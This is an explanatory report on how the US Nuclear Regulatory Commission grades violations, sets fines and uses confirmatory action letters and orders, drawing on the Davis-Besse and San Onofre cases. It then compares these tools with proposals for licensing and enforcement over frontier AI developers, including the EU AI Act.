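# Confirmatory action letters and the US nuclear regulator's enforcement powers as models for regulating AI

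## How the NRC grades violations and sets penalties

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and oversees the country's civilian nuclear reactors and radioactive materials. It enforces its rules with measures of increasing severity, from requiring an operator to fix a small breach to ordering a plant to shut down. One measure in between, the confirmatory action letter, records what an operator has voluntarily agreed to do about a safety concern. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed the NRC as a model for regulating the companies that build the most capable AI systems. How far the model applies to AI depends on the details of the nuclear rules, which start from the licence.

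### The licence and the enforcement ladder

The NRC draws its powers mainly from two statutes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides broad authority to license and regulate the civilian use of nuclear materials, and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the agency. Nobody may start building a reactor without the NRC's permission. Licensees must follow the conditions of their licence and the general regulations, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke the licence. The agency holds licensees responsible for what their employees, contractors and vendors do, and it can also act against some of those people and firms directly.

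The NRC (2025) explains how it uses these powers in its Enforcement Policy. This is a policy statement, not a regulation, so the commission may depart from it in a particular case. Under the policy, the NRC presumes that a plant adequately protects the public if it complies with the requirements. But the NRC may demand more than the existing rules require if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, and it may let a plant keep running despite a breach that poses little risk.

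Arranged from mildest to most severe, the NRC's measures form an enforcement ladder:

1. Minor violation: the licensee must correct it, but the NRC takes no enforcement action and normally leaves it out of inspection reports.
2. Uncited violation (the NRC's own word is "noncited"): the NRC describes the breach in an inspection report and requires no written reply.
3. Confirmatory action letter: the NRC records a licensee's voluntary agreement to take stated actions about a significant safety concern.
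4. Notice of violation: a written finding that the licensee broke a binding requirement, which it normally has to answer in writing.
5. Civil penalty: a fine that the NRC imposes without a criminal case.
6. Confirmatory order: a legally binding order whose terms the NRC and the licensee have agreed beforehand.
7. Order: a binding directive to change, suspend or revoke a licence, to stop a practice or to take other action.

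The NRC's enforcement actions don't follow a strict sequence. The agency classifies a confirmatory action letter as an administrative action that supplements enforcement, and it may issue an order instead of a penalty or alongside one. It can also send a "demand for information" while it decides whether to issue an order. The Department of Justice may prosecute some violations as crimes.

### Finding and grading a violation

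In an enforcement case, the NRC identifies a violation, assesses how serious it is, and then responds with one of the measures on the enforcement ladder. It learns of violations through inspections, investigations, licensees' own reports, and allegations that it substantiates.

The NRC considers four factors when it assesses a violation. The first is whether the violation had actual consequences, such as a release of radiation, an exposure above the legal limit or damage to a reactor core. The second is whether it had potential consequences, meaning that it created a credible path to an accident or a security failure even though none occurred. The third is whether it impaired the NRC's ability to oversee the licensee, for example because the licensee supplied incomplete information or changed something at the plant without the required approval. Even an accidental failure to report counts,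 because the NRC and its licensees both monitor safety largely through records and reports. However, the NRC does not normally cite a licensee for failing to report a condition it was unaware of, though it does normally cite one that knew the facts but did not realise it had to report them.

The remaining factor is wilfulness, which covers both deliberate violations and careless disregard of a requirement. Wilful violations typically lead to escalated enforcement, the NRC's term for action on more serious violations, including penalties and orders. The agency considers how senior the person involved was and any money gained. If a licensee refuses to correct a minor violation within a reasonable time, the NRC no longer treats it as minor.

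Under what it calls traditional enforcement, the NRC assigns a violation one of four severity levels. Level I covers violations that had or could have had serious safety or security consequences, such as a safety system failing when it was needed in an actual event. Level II is for significant consequences, as when such a system could not have worked for an extended period, and level III is for moderate ones, as when it could not have worked for a relatively short time. Level IV violations are more than minor but carry little or no potential for harm. Escalated enforcement applies to levels I through III. The levels are relative to the activity, so a level I violation in construction does not imply as immediate a danger to the public as one in reactor operation.

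The NRC handles most violations at power reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process, which it has run since 2000 and which gives each inspection finding a colour according to its risk. In the August 2025 policy, green meant very low safety or security significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Findings above green count as escalated. A violation behind a coloured finding does not normally get a severity level, and it does not normally lead to a fine unless it had actual consequences. The NRC uses traditional enforcement for reactor violations that had such consequences, were wilful, may have impaired its oversight, or have no associated inspection finding.

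A revision of the policy that took effect on February 27, 2026 kept the colours but removed their verbal descriptions (NRC, 2026). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), this was done so that the policy stays usable while the NRC rewrites its separate guidance on reactor oversight under a presidential order. The NRC has since updated its definitions of white and yellow (*Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026), so the older wordings are a guide and no longer the exact text. The draft of the revision also sharpened the treatment of violations that impair oversight. In the version attached to Wright's *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, with which the commission's chairman approved the changes, such a violation is typically level III or more severe if it involved licensee officials and the NRC would probably have decided differently without it. If the decision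 would probably have been the same, level IV is typical.

### Citations and conferences

The NRC normally treats Level IV violations and those behind green findings as uncited violations. The conditions depend on the licensee's corrective action programme, its internal system for logging and fixing faults. If the NRC has judged that programme adequate, the licensee must enter the violation in it and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be wilful, with narrow exceptions. Under traditional enforcement, it also must not be a repeat that the NRC identified and that earlier corrective action should have prevented. A licensee without an approved programme can avoid a citation only if it found the violation itself. Reactors nearly always meet these conditions. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* counts 362 uncited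 violations at reactors in fiscal 2025 and two cited ones at the same low grade.

A licensee that receives a notice of violation must normally explain in writing why the violation happened (or why it disputes it), what it has done to correct the violation, what resulted, what it still plans to do, and when it will be in full compliance. For violations at severity levels I to III, and for findings above green, the NRC may require the answer under oath.

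Before it decides on escalated action, the NRC typically offers the licensee a conference, normally at a regional office and open to public observation. Under traditional enforcement, the two sides discuss the facts, the root causes, any missed opportunities to catch the problem, and the corrective action so far. For a reactor finding, they discuss its significance. The licensee may respond in writing instead, and in some cases the NRC offers mediation, which usually produces a confirmatory order. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 gives an average processing time of 101 days for ordinary escalated cases and 229 days for those that involved NRC investigators.

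### Calculating a penalty

The NRC considers a fine for every violation at levels I to III. It looks first at how serious the violation is and second at the licensee's ability to pay. A fine is not supposed to put the licensee out of business or make it less able to operate safely. When the NRC wants to stop an activity, it issues an order instead.

The NRC calculates a fine from a base amount that varies with the type of licensee. In the August 2025 table, the base amount is $360,000 for a power reactor, $36,000 for an industrial radiographer and $18,000 for a medical or other small user of radioactive material. The fine is 100% of the base amount for a level I violation, 80% for level II and 50% for level III. In January 2025, the NRC proposed a $9,000 fine against Paramount Builders for going beyond the purposes its licence authorised. That was a level III violation, and the fine was half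 of the $18,000 base amount for a small user.

The NRC then asks four questions to decide what happens to the base amount. It first checks the licensee's record over the past two years or the last two inspections, whichever period is longer. If the record shows no escalated action and the new violation is non-wilful and at level III, the agency skips the next question and asks about corrective action.

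In all other cases, the NRC asks whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem. A licensee that finds a problem before it causes an event normally gets credit, even if it had earlier chances to notice. If an NRC inspector found the problem, the NRC considers whether the licensee should reasonably have found it sooner. For example, a valve plainly out of position or a pump making an unusual noise counts against the licensee. The licensee has to present its own case for credit because the NRC will not search for the evidence.

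The NRC next decides whether to give the licensee credit for corrective action, which must be prompt and comprehensive. The licensee has to restore safety at once and then fix the underlying cause, including at its other sites where the same failure could occur. The decision depends heavily on whether the NRC had to push the licensee to respond adequately. Without this credit, the penalty is always at least the base amount. The draft behind the 2026 revision tightened the timing by normally measuring promptness from the day the licensee first became aware of the problem, whoever found it. The older policy sometimes measured it only from when the NRC gave notice.

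Finally, the NRC decides whether to use its discretion to raise or lower the fine. Without that adjustment, the outcome is no fine, the base amount, or twice the base amount.

For a level III violation at a power reactor the base is $360,000 × 50% = $180,000, and the questions lead to these results:

| Record and type of violation | Credit for finding it | Credit for correcting it | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
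| No recent escalated action, not wilful | Not considered | Yes | $0 |
| No recent escalated action, not wilful | Not considered | No | $180,000 |
| Recent escalated action, or wilful | Yes | Yes | $0 |
| Recent escalated action, or wilful | Yes | No | $180,000 |
| Recent escalated action, or wilful | No | Yes | $180,000 |
| Recent escalated action, or wilful | No | No | $360,000 |

In a 2024 level III case, the NRC sent the operator of the Hatch nuclear plant a notice of violation without a fine after a senior radiation protection technician falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys.

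No fine for a single violation may exceed the legal maximum for one day, $372,240, which limits the effect of doubling at the higher levels. For a power reactor, the level I base is $360,000, so doubling adds only $12,240. At level II, the base is $288,000, and the limit reduces the doubled fine from $576,000 to $372,240. Doubling has its full effect for power reactors only at level III.

The NRC can fine a licensee more than the ceiling by treating each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. It may do this when the licensee knew of a violation of at least level III and had a clear opportunity to correct it but failed to. It charges the normal amount for the first day and then sets a daily sum case by case, after consulting the commissioners. A level III violation that a reactor operator knowingly left uncorrected for 30 days could in principle cost about $11 million ($180,000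 plus 29 days at the maximum).

The maximum normally rises with inflation every January, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of price data for October 2025. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) confirms that it stays at $372,240 per violation per day. The base amounts are slightly less certain. The table's rule is to round the maximum down to the nearest $10,000, which now gives $370,000 for a reactor and $185,000 at level III. A footnote lets the NRC go above the printed figures when the maximum has risen, but the February 2026 notice lists no new amounts among its changes. The revision did settle which year's amounts apply. The main text of the August 2025 policy used the date of the violation, while a note under its table used the date of assessment. The commission chose the date of assessment,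 as Morgan Lewis reported.

### How often the NRC fines anyone

Fines are uncommon, and most are small. The NRC took 71 escalated actions in 2025, according to *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*, Morgan Lewis' summary of the agency's annual report. Users of nuclear materials accounted for 46 of them, operating reactors for 23 and fuel facilities for two. Of the 71 actions, 56 were notices of violation without a fine. Another 12 were notices with proposed fines, which totalled $203,400, an average of about $17,000, and none went to a reactor licensee. In 2024 the NRC took 73 escalated actions, including 54 notices without a fine and 14 with fines totalling $188,000, all for materials users.

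The absence of reactor fines is partly by design, because violations behind coloured findings are normally exempt from them. But reactors accounted for a substantial portion of the total fines proposed in 2021.

The NRC regards a large share of notices without fines as a good result because, in its view, this shows that most licensees find and correct violations themselves. But under its rules, a licensee with a clean record avoids a fine for a non-wilful level III violation by correcting it well, even if an NRC inspector found it. A notice without a fine is therefore decent evidence that the licensee corrected the violation, but weak evidence that the licensee found it. Some of the notices are not good evidence of either. Of the 54 in 2024, 13 went to individuals, and of the seven that went to reactor licensees, four concerned white findings, for which the NRC does not normally consider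 a fine.

The same numbers could also mean that the fines are too rare and too small to deter anyone. All the fines proposed in 2025 total less than the base amount for one level I violation at a reactor. An operator with a clean record can expect to pay nothing for its first non-wilful level III violation as long as it corrects the problem, so it has little financial reason to look for one. An operator can also avoid a fine through negotiation. After a valve mispositioning event at the Quad Cities plant, the NRC identified six apparent violations. In July 2025 it agreed to cite none of them and impose no penalty in return for a binding programme of corrective action.

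A fine is only one consequence of escalated action. The action stays on the licensee's record for the next case and can lead to closer inspection. The NRC can also suspend the licence, which presumably worries an operator more than a $180,000 fine.

The NRC recorded seven violations linked to white findings at reactors in fiscal 2025 and none linked to yellow or red findings. 2024 was the twelfth year in a row without a red finding. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top performance category. The NRC also carried out 156 security inspections at power plants in 2025, which led to 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated actions.

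But these counts also depend on how closely inspectors look. In the NRC's northeastern region, the average number of low-grade enforcement actions per reactor rose from 2.73 in 2020 to 5.67 in 2024. The NRC thinks the general rise probably occurred because inspectors returned to the plants after the pandemic and resumed full inspection samples. To tell whether a low count reflects deterrence or weak detection, one would have to compare plants or periods with different amounts of inspection, using a separate measure of safety such as equipment failures. In 2026 the commission approved the largest changes to reactor oversight since 2000. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in inspection resources at about 38% for safety and 50% for security. If recorded violations fall after that, the reason could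 be less inspection rather than better conduct by licensees.

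## Confirmatory action letters and binding orders

An ordinary escalated case takes the NRC months. A confirmatory action letter is one of its faster tools for safety problems that cannot wait that long. At a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, employees discovered during a maintenance shutdown that uranium-bearing material had built up in a scrubber, a system that removes unwanted material from the plant's processes. The build-up had no actual safety consequences, but the company committed to a list of corrective actions before it restarted some of its uranium processing, and the NRC confirmed the list in a letter, according to TMIA's *NRC Sends Confirmatory Action Letter to Westinghouse Nuclear Fuel Facility*.

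### From agreement to closure

According to the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Manual* (2024), the NRC can send a confirmatory action letter to a licensee, or to a vendor or contractor under its jurisdiction, but generally not to an individual. Its staff need a sound technical or regulatory reason for the actions they want. Under the 2024 manual, the problem also had to be serious enough that the staff would probably issue an order if the licensee refused. The agreement is voluntary, but a licensee that declines can expect an order.

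A letter can cover an audit, better training or procedures, equipment maintenance, an analysis of why something failed, or tighter control of radioactive material. The licensee can also agree to suspend operations for a time, or not to resume them until the NRC approves. If a user of radioactive material is breaking a licence condition that doesn't specify what to do or how quickly to restore compliance, the NRC can confirm temporary safeguards by letter and may then not need to suspend the work immediately.

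The NRC and the licensee may have to negotiate before they agree. Sometimes the licensee writes first, listing what it intends to do, and the NRC replies with a brief letter accepting those commitments, though the staff should not do this routinely. The staff should instead issue an order if the licensee will not agree to necessary actions, if its integrity is in question, if it might not keep its word, or if the staff have concluded that a letter won't work. They must also use an order to remove a person from licensed work, because that person is entitled to an opportunity for a hearing.

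The head of the NRC's regional office signs most letters, and the director of the relevant headquarters office signs the rest. A letter to an operating reactor also needs the agreement of the headquarters director for reactor regulation. The agency's Office of Enforcement must be consulted but has no veto.

In the letter, the NRC describes the problem and how and when it was discovered. It names the people who reached the agreement, gives the date, and notes whether they spoke by telephone or in person. It then lists each action, with a completion date where appropriate. The NRC's *Form 24*, the template for these letters, requires the licensee to write to the NRC if it understands the agreement differently, cannot meet the schedule, or intends to change or drop a commitment, and when it has completed the actions. The licensee must give advance notice of a schedule change. The template does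 not require the NRC's consent to a change, so if the NRC objects, it has to persuade the licensee or issue an order.

The NRC publishes the letter and the reply where possible, but does not routinely issue a press release. It decides case by case whether to inspect the work before closing the letter. Every office that helped draft the letter must agree that the licensee has done enough, and the issuing office then closes it in writing. The NRC can orally permit a plant to restart and send the paperwork afterwards. The Office of Enforcement tracks open letters in a central database and must have the process audited periodically. When inspectors check the promised work, they follow an NRC procedure, *Follow-up on Traditional Enforcement Actions* (2026), which also covers orders.

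### The change of definition in 2026

Under the August 2025 policy, the NRC used confirmatory action letters to confirm steps that a company had volunteered to take "to remove significant concerns" about safety, the safeguarding of nuclear material or the environment. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* (Dorman, 2024), the staff had already asked the commissioners to replace "significant" with "specific".

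The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* gives three reasons for removing the word "significant" from the definition of a confirmatory action letter. The word also describes violations at severity level II, but a letter is not an enforcement action. The old wording no longer matched practice either, because the NRC uses letters to record the commitments in a reactor operator's performance improvement plan, and most parts of such a plan do not address a significant safety concern. Finally, the definition set a stricter test for a letter than for a confirmatory order, even though only the order is enforceable.

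Nobody commented on this change during the public consultation. The commission approved the package, subject to edits, in November 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), and the new policy took effect on February 27, 2026. In July 2026 the NRC removed references to the definition from its manual because the new policy had updated the definition. The current definition therefore very probably refers to "specific concerns", and the agreement is still voluntary.

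*Staff Guidance on the Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* (Taylor, 1992), the last guidance on letters that the NRC rewrote from scratch, limited them to problems for which the staff "would not hesitate" to issue an order if the licensee refused. By 2024 the test was whether the staff would "likely" issue one. This change makes letters available for smaller problems, but it may also weaken them. If a letter now deals with a concern that would never justify an order, a licensee that misses a deadline has less reason to fear one.

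### What happens when a licensee breaks its word

The commitments in a confirmatory action letter are not legally binding, but the licensee has a binding duty to report on them under section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act. Missing a deadline in the letter is therefore not a violation in itself, but the NRC can treat a failure to report the missed deadline like any other violation.

The NRC can respond to a broken commitment in three ways. It can send a notice of deviation, a written finding that the licensee failed to keep a commitment that was not legally binding, and ask for the reasons, the corrective steps and a completion date. It can issue an order that turns the commitments into requirements. Or it can send a demand for information if the failure makes it doubt that it can rely on the licensee at all. It cannot fine the licensee for breaking the commitment, because a fine requires a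 violation.

The 1992 guidance grew out of a dispute over whether the NRC could revoke a licence because the licensee broke commitments in a letter. The question arose in a case involving a company called Wrangler Laboratories, and the commissioners asked the staff to address it. Taylor answered indirectly, saying that the NRC could convert the commitments into requirements by order, and that a violation of the order could then justify further enforcement.

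The NRC may still cite or fine a licensee for the violation that led to a letter. But agreeing to the letter gives the licensee some protection. If the violation continues afterward, the NRC normally takes no additional action, as long as the licensee has put in place the temporary safeguards the NRC accepted.

### Demands and orders

A demand for information is binding, but it only requires the licensee to reply in writing and under oath, within 20 days unless the NRC sets another deadline. The NRC's staff are supposed to send one only if a poor answer would probably lead to an order or other enforcement action. In a typical demand, the NRC asks why it can have confidence in the licensee. If the licensee doesn't reply in time, the NRC considers changing, suspending or revoking the licence.

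An order can impose almost any action that a letter records, with or without the licensee's consent. The NRC normally has to offer a hearing before an order takes effect. But it can make an order effective immediately if the violation was wilful, or if it finds that public health, safety or interest, or the common defence and security, requires this. The NRC must notify the commissioners in writing of every enforcement order, and regional staff must coordinate each order with headquarters and the agency's lawyers.

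A confirmatory order binds a licensee to terms it has already agreed to. Many of these orders come from mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a result. Mediation is voluntary, and either side can leave at any time. The NRC can offer mediation before a conference with the licensee, after it issues a notice of violation or proposes a fine, or when it imposes the fine. The talks are confidential, but the NRC normally publishes the resulting order and announces it in a press release.

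The NRC and the Quad Cities plant reached a settlement through mediation on June 17 and 18, 2025, and the order followed on July 16. The NRC gave up its citations and any fine. According to the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* (2025), the plant agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions.

The NRC expects to get more from such a bargain than from ordinary enforcement, which typically seeks only to restore compliance. For example, a company might agree to make changes at all its plants after a problem at one of them. One commenter on the 2024 proposal called this expectation arbitrary and said mediation should look for the best balance of corrective actions, not simply more of them. The NRC's staff replied that it is fair to expect broader action in exchange for dropping a fine or describing wrongdoing in softer terms. That principle is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check whether the NRC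 follows it, because they see the final terms but not what each side first asked for.

### Davis-Besse

The most serious case of bargaining over a shutdown began in August 2001, when the NRC asked operators of pressurised water reactors about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspections at one plant had found cracks running around the nozzles, and a nozzle that cracked all the way round could break off and let cooling water escape. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.

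In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31 but never issued it. The NRC instead accepted FirstEnergy's offer to bring its planned shutdown forward to February 16 and take some precautions in the meantime.

In March 2002, while the plant was shut down, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor lid. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, to hold back the high-pressure water in the reactor.

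The NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter within days. The company agreed to preserve the damaged parts as evidence, find the root cause, and keep the reactor shut until the NRC approved a restart. The reactor stayed shut for two years while the company replaced the lid and a special NRC panel oversaw the recovery.

In March 2004, the NRC approved the restart and issued a confirmatory order, EA-03-214, the same day. The order required FirstEnergy to pay for annual outside assessments of its operations, engineering, corrective action programme and safety culture for five years. In April 2005, the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and the company paid it. In 2006, FirstEnergy also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC in 2001 while arguing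 that the plant could safely keep running.

The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, investigated why the NRC never issued the 2001 order, and reported in December 2002 that the decision was made in large part to reduce the financial cost to FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also criticised the NRC for seeming to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before acting. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, rejected the conclusion that the agency had put the company's finances before safety.

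The confirmatory action letter came only after the damage was discovered, so it was not to blame for the failure in 2001. But the informal deal had a weakness that a letter can also have. The NRC was relying on information from a company that lost money every day the plant was shut, and some of that information was false. An order to shut down by December 31 would have exposed the hole about six weeks earlier.

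The letter worked, in that FirstEnergy did not restart without approval. This is only modest evidence that letters work in general, because no operator could realistically have restarted a reactor with a hole in its lid, and the NRC would surely have issued an order if FirstEnergy had tried. The 1992 guidance had advised staff to consider an order for long shutdowns in which the NRC wanted a say over the restart. Taylor warned that a letter was not enough if the NRC wanted to make its approval a binding condition. At Davis-Besse, the NRC used a letter while the plant was shut and an order only for the period after the restart, when the company would have had more freedom to neglect its promises.

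### San Onofre

At the San Onofre plant in California, the dispute was over whether the NRC could use a letter to avoid a public hearing. In January 2012, a tube in one of the plant's nearly new steam generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in tubes at both operating reactors. In March, the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter to the operator, Southern California Edison, which agreed to keep both reactors shut until the NRC finished reviewing the company's repairs and analysis. In October, Edison proposed to run one of them, Unit 2, at 70% power for five months and then inspect the tubes again.

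Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests are affected have a right to ask for a hearing when the NRC amends a licence, but not when it sends a confirmatory action letter. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the NRC was in effect deciding on a licence amendment without calling it one. The commission referred the question to a licensing board, a panel of the NRC's administrative judges.

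The board agreed with Friends of the Earth in May 2013, ruling in LBP-13-7 that the review under the letter was a de facto licence amendment proceeding because Edison's restart plan went beyond what the existing licence allowed. The ruling meant that opponents could have had a hearing before any restart. Less than a month later, Edison announced that it would close the plant permanently, citing uncertainty about when it could restart. The commission vacated the board's decision later that year because the closure had made the dispute moot.

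The decision is therefore not a binding precedent, and the commission did not rule on whether the board had been right. The NRC's official position is that a letter cannot change a licence. Its letter template includes a sentence to that effect, and under its manual, staff must handle anything that amounts to an amendment through the separate amendment process. But these rules don't settle whether a particular plan amounts to an amendment, which was the question at San Onofre. Under the letter process, the NRC's own staff decide that by comparing the plan with the licence, unless an outside party persuades the commission to let a board review the question.

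### Arguments for and against letters

The main argument for letters is speed. A regional office can agree on the terms by telephone and send the letter as soon as the right officials have approved it, without drafting a new rule or preparing for a hearing. The licensee can also promise things that no regulation requires, such as an independent audit. A letter doesn't rule out an order. The NRC can confirm an immediate shutdown by letter and follow it with an order, as Taylor recommended for long shutdowns when time was short.

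Speed is a weaker argument for confirmatory action letters when the danger is severe, because the NRC can then make an order effective immediately. Their advantage is greatest when a problem is urgent but not dangerous enough to justify an immediate order, or when the NRC and the licensee already agree on what to do.

Letters also create a public record of what the licensee promised, by what date, and who made the agreement. This is better than an informal understanding like the one reached over Davis-Besse in 2001. But the public does not see the negotiation and has no right to challenge the terms. An order gives a hearing right to people it adversely affects, but this usually helps those who think the order is too strict more than those who think the NRC asked for too little.

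A letter can work well as long as the licensee believes that the NRC would otherwise issue an order, so the objection that letters are too weak is only partly right. That belief depends on the NRC's legal powers and its willingness to use them. In 2001 the NRC had the power to shut down Davis-Besse and a draft order ready, but it still accepted a later shutdown date.

A good record of compliance with letters would also be weaker evidence that letters work than it seems. The NRC tells its staff not to use them with licensees whose integrity is in doubt or who might break their promises, so the companies that receive letters should be those most likely to comply anyway.

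## What AI proposals and laws take from nuclear enforcement

Writing on nuclear lessons for AI has mostly covered weapons, treaties and the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy and sorts them into four groups. Three cover the technology's early years, international security, and international institutions. The NRC appears mainly in the fourth, which covers domestic safety regulation.

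### The survey of nuclear analogies

Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. The survey includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, plus others from their reference lists. It excludes works that mention the nuclear analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI.

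Several works in the fourth group treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as possible models for AI regulation. Some call for a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Others propose a regulator with deep technical expertise that monitors AI from development through deployment, or private auditors working under public oversight. A few draw on nuclear liability law or the nuclear industry's incident reporting system. Hatz describes this literature as fairly new and quite optimistic.

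Hatz's account of these lessons covers little of what a regulator does after it finds a breach, and leaves out fines, suspensions and negotiated corrections. The literature search may partly explain this, because Hatz's example keywords include "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and a paper on NRC enforcement might contain neither. But the main AI proposals have much the same gap.

### Proof of safety

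In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues borrow the principle that a company must prove an activity safe before starting it. A regulator would list categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each, and a developer would have to show that its work stays below those limits. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

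The evidence could come from a model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings or its training process. The regulator could also consider the developer's information security, its safety culture and its plans for emergencies. Those plans might include a "kill switch" that would let the government halt a dangerous experiment.

The argument for this approach is that a lack of evidence of danger is not evidence of safety when nobody fully understands the system. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle. He argued that earlier flights had survived damage the designers did not expect, but that this did not guarantee the next one would.

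The nuclear numbers behind the proposal are easy to misread. Wasil and colleagues cite an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, but their own limits for AI have no time period. They also cite a 0.1% limit on the risk of death from reactor accidents, and explain in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks people already face. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil had described a similar figure as a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks near a reactor, which is a different quantity. The NRC published the 0.1% figure as a safety goal, so an inspector cannot cite a plant for failing to meet it.

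*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses the core-damage figure in a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The project's own board would judge the proof, so this would be internal control rather than NRC-style regulation. The paper also acknowledges that a watertight safety case for a very advanced model may not be possible before training.

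### Licences, inspections and the power to stop

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, propose an AI regulator closer to the NRC itself. They point out that regulators cannot directly audit a deep-learning system against rules, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than deliberate design. But they would still keep the expert agency, which they think has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. Their version would have consolidated authority over AI, license it, and require companies to disclose their training data and modelling. It would also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, and could intervene rapidly. The aim is to contain the risks of today's opaque models while researchers work on designs they can prove safe.

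*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the approval process in more detail, but its main model is the FAA. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation before training a model above a large threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets them. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy the model and what safety measures must continue afterward.

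The case for this process rests partly on the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. It also rests on the small number of models a regulator would have to examine. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, as one of five major challenges. A certificate for public release would do little about a model that its developer uses only internally.

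Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes adding powers in stages. At first, companies would notify the government before the largest training runs. Later they would also submit risk assessments, which could take the form of safety cases, the structured arguments that nuclear plants need to show that an activity is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator might have to approve each run in advance. It would receive reports on the use of large data centres, might inspect them, and could halt a run that broke the rules. The companies responsible might also face sanctions, depending on how culpable they were.

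Belfield proposes restricting access to hardware in place of the threat of losing a licence. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. If a finished model was not shown to be safe enough, the regulator could ask for more tests, safeguards or training before approving its release.

| Work | Permission to operate | Checks | Power to stop |
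|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Proof that risks are below set limits | Review of technical evidence and safety culture | Emergency halt, or withdrawal of a model |
| Judge and colleagues | Licence | Disclosure and formal verification | Rapid intervention |
| *Certified Safe* | Authorisation to train, then approval to deploy | Monitored training and agreed experiments | Refusal of either approval |
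| Belfield | Risk assessment, later approval in advance | Usage reports and inspections | Halting a training run, or denying access to chips |

Some writers draw on nuclear law but not on the NRC's enforcement powers. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues use the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. The Act caps what the industry must pay after a nuclear accident. They suggest that a federal body certify AI companies' safety practices, and argue that a liability cap could encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily.

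### The middle of the enforcement ladder

No published AI proposal appears to mention the confirmatory action letter. The proposals that draw on nuclear regulation borrow licensing and the power to stop an activity, but mostly leave out intermediate enforcement steps. Belfield's extra tests and safeguards come closest to such a step, but they are conditions for approving a release, whereas a confirmatory action letter addresses a problem at a plant that is already licensed.

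A closer equivalent is the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), though it is not based on the NRC. Each month, a simulated regulator either does nothing or takes one of six measures: asking companies for voluntary safety pledges, publishing an advisory, requiring safety reports, ordering an audit, imposing a financial penalty or opening an emergency investigation. In one version, it must wait three months before requesting pledges again and ten months before imposing another penalty.

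These pledges differ from a confirmatory action letter because the regulator can request them without identifying a specific problem or setting a deadline. The regulator also cannot stop a company from operating, so a company risks less by refusing than a nuclear operator does.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends an approach in which letters might be useful, although it does not propose them. Regulators would begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and write more specific rules over time. The paper's reasons are that safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Under this approach, a regulator would often want a specific change that no rule requires, and a letter could record the developer's agreement to make it.

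Voluntary commitments can also have legal effects without a regulator. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is common in an industry. But courts usually consider negligence only after someone has suffered harm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than these proposals in one respect, by allowing the regulator to make commitments binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

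Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. This power resembles the NRC's demand for information, but the European Commission can also use it for routine checks.

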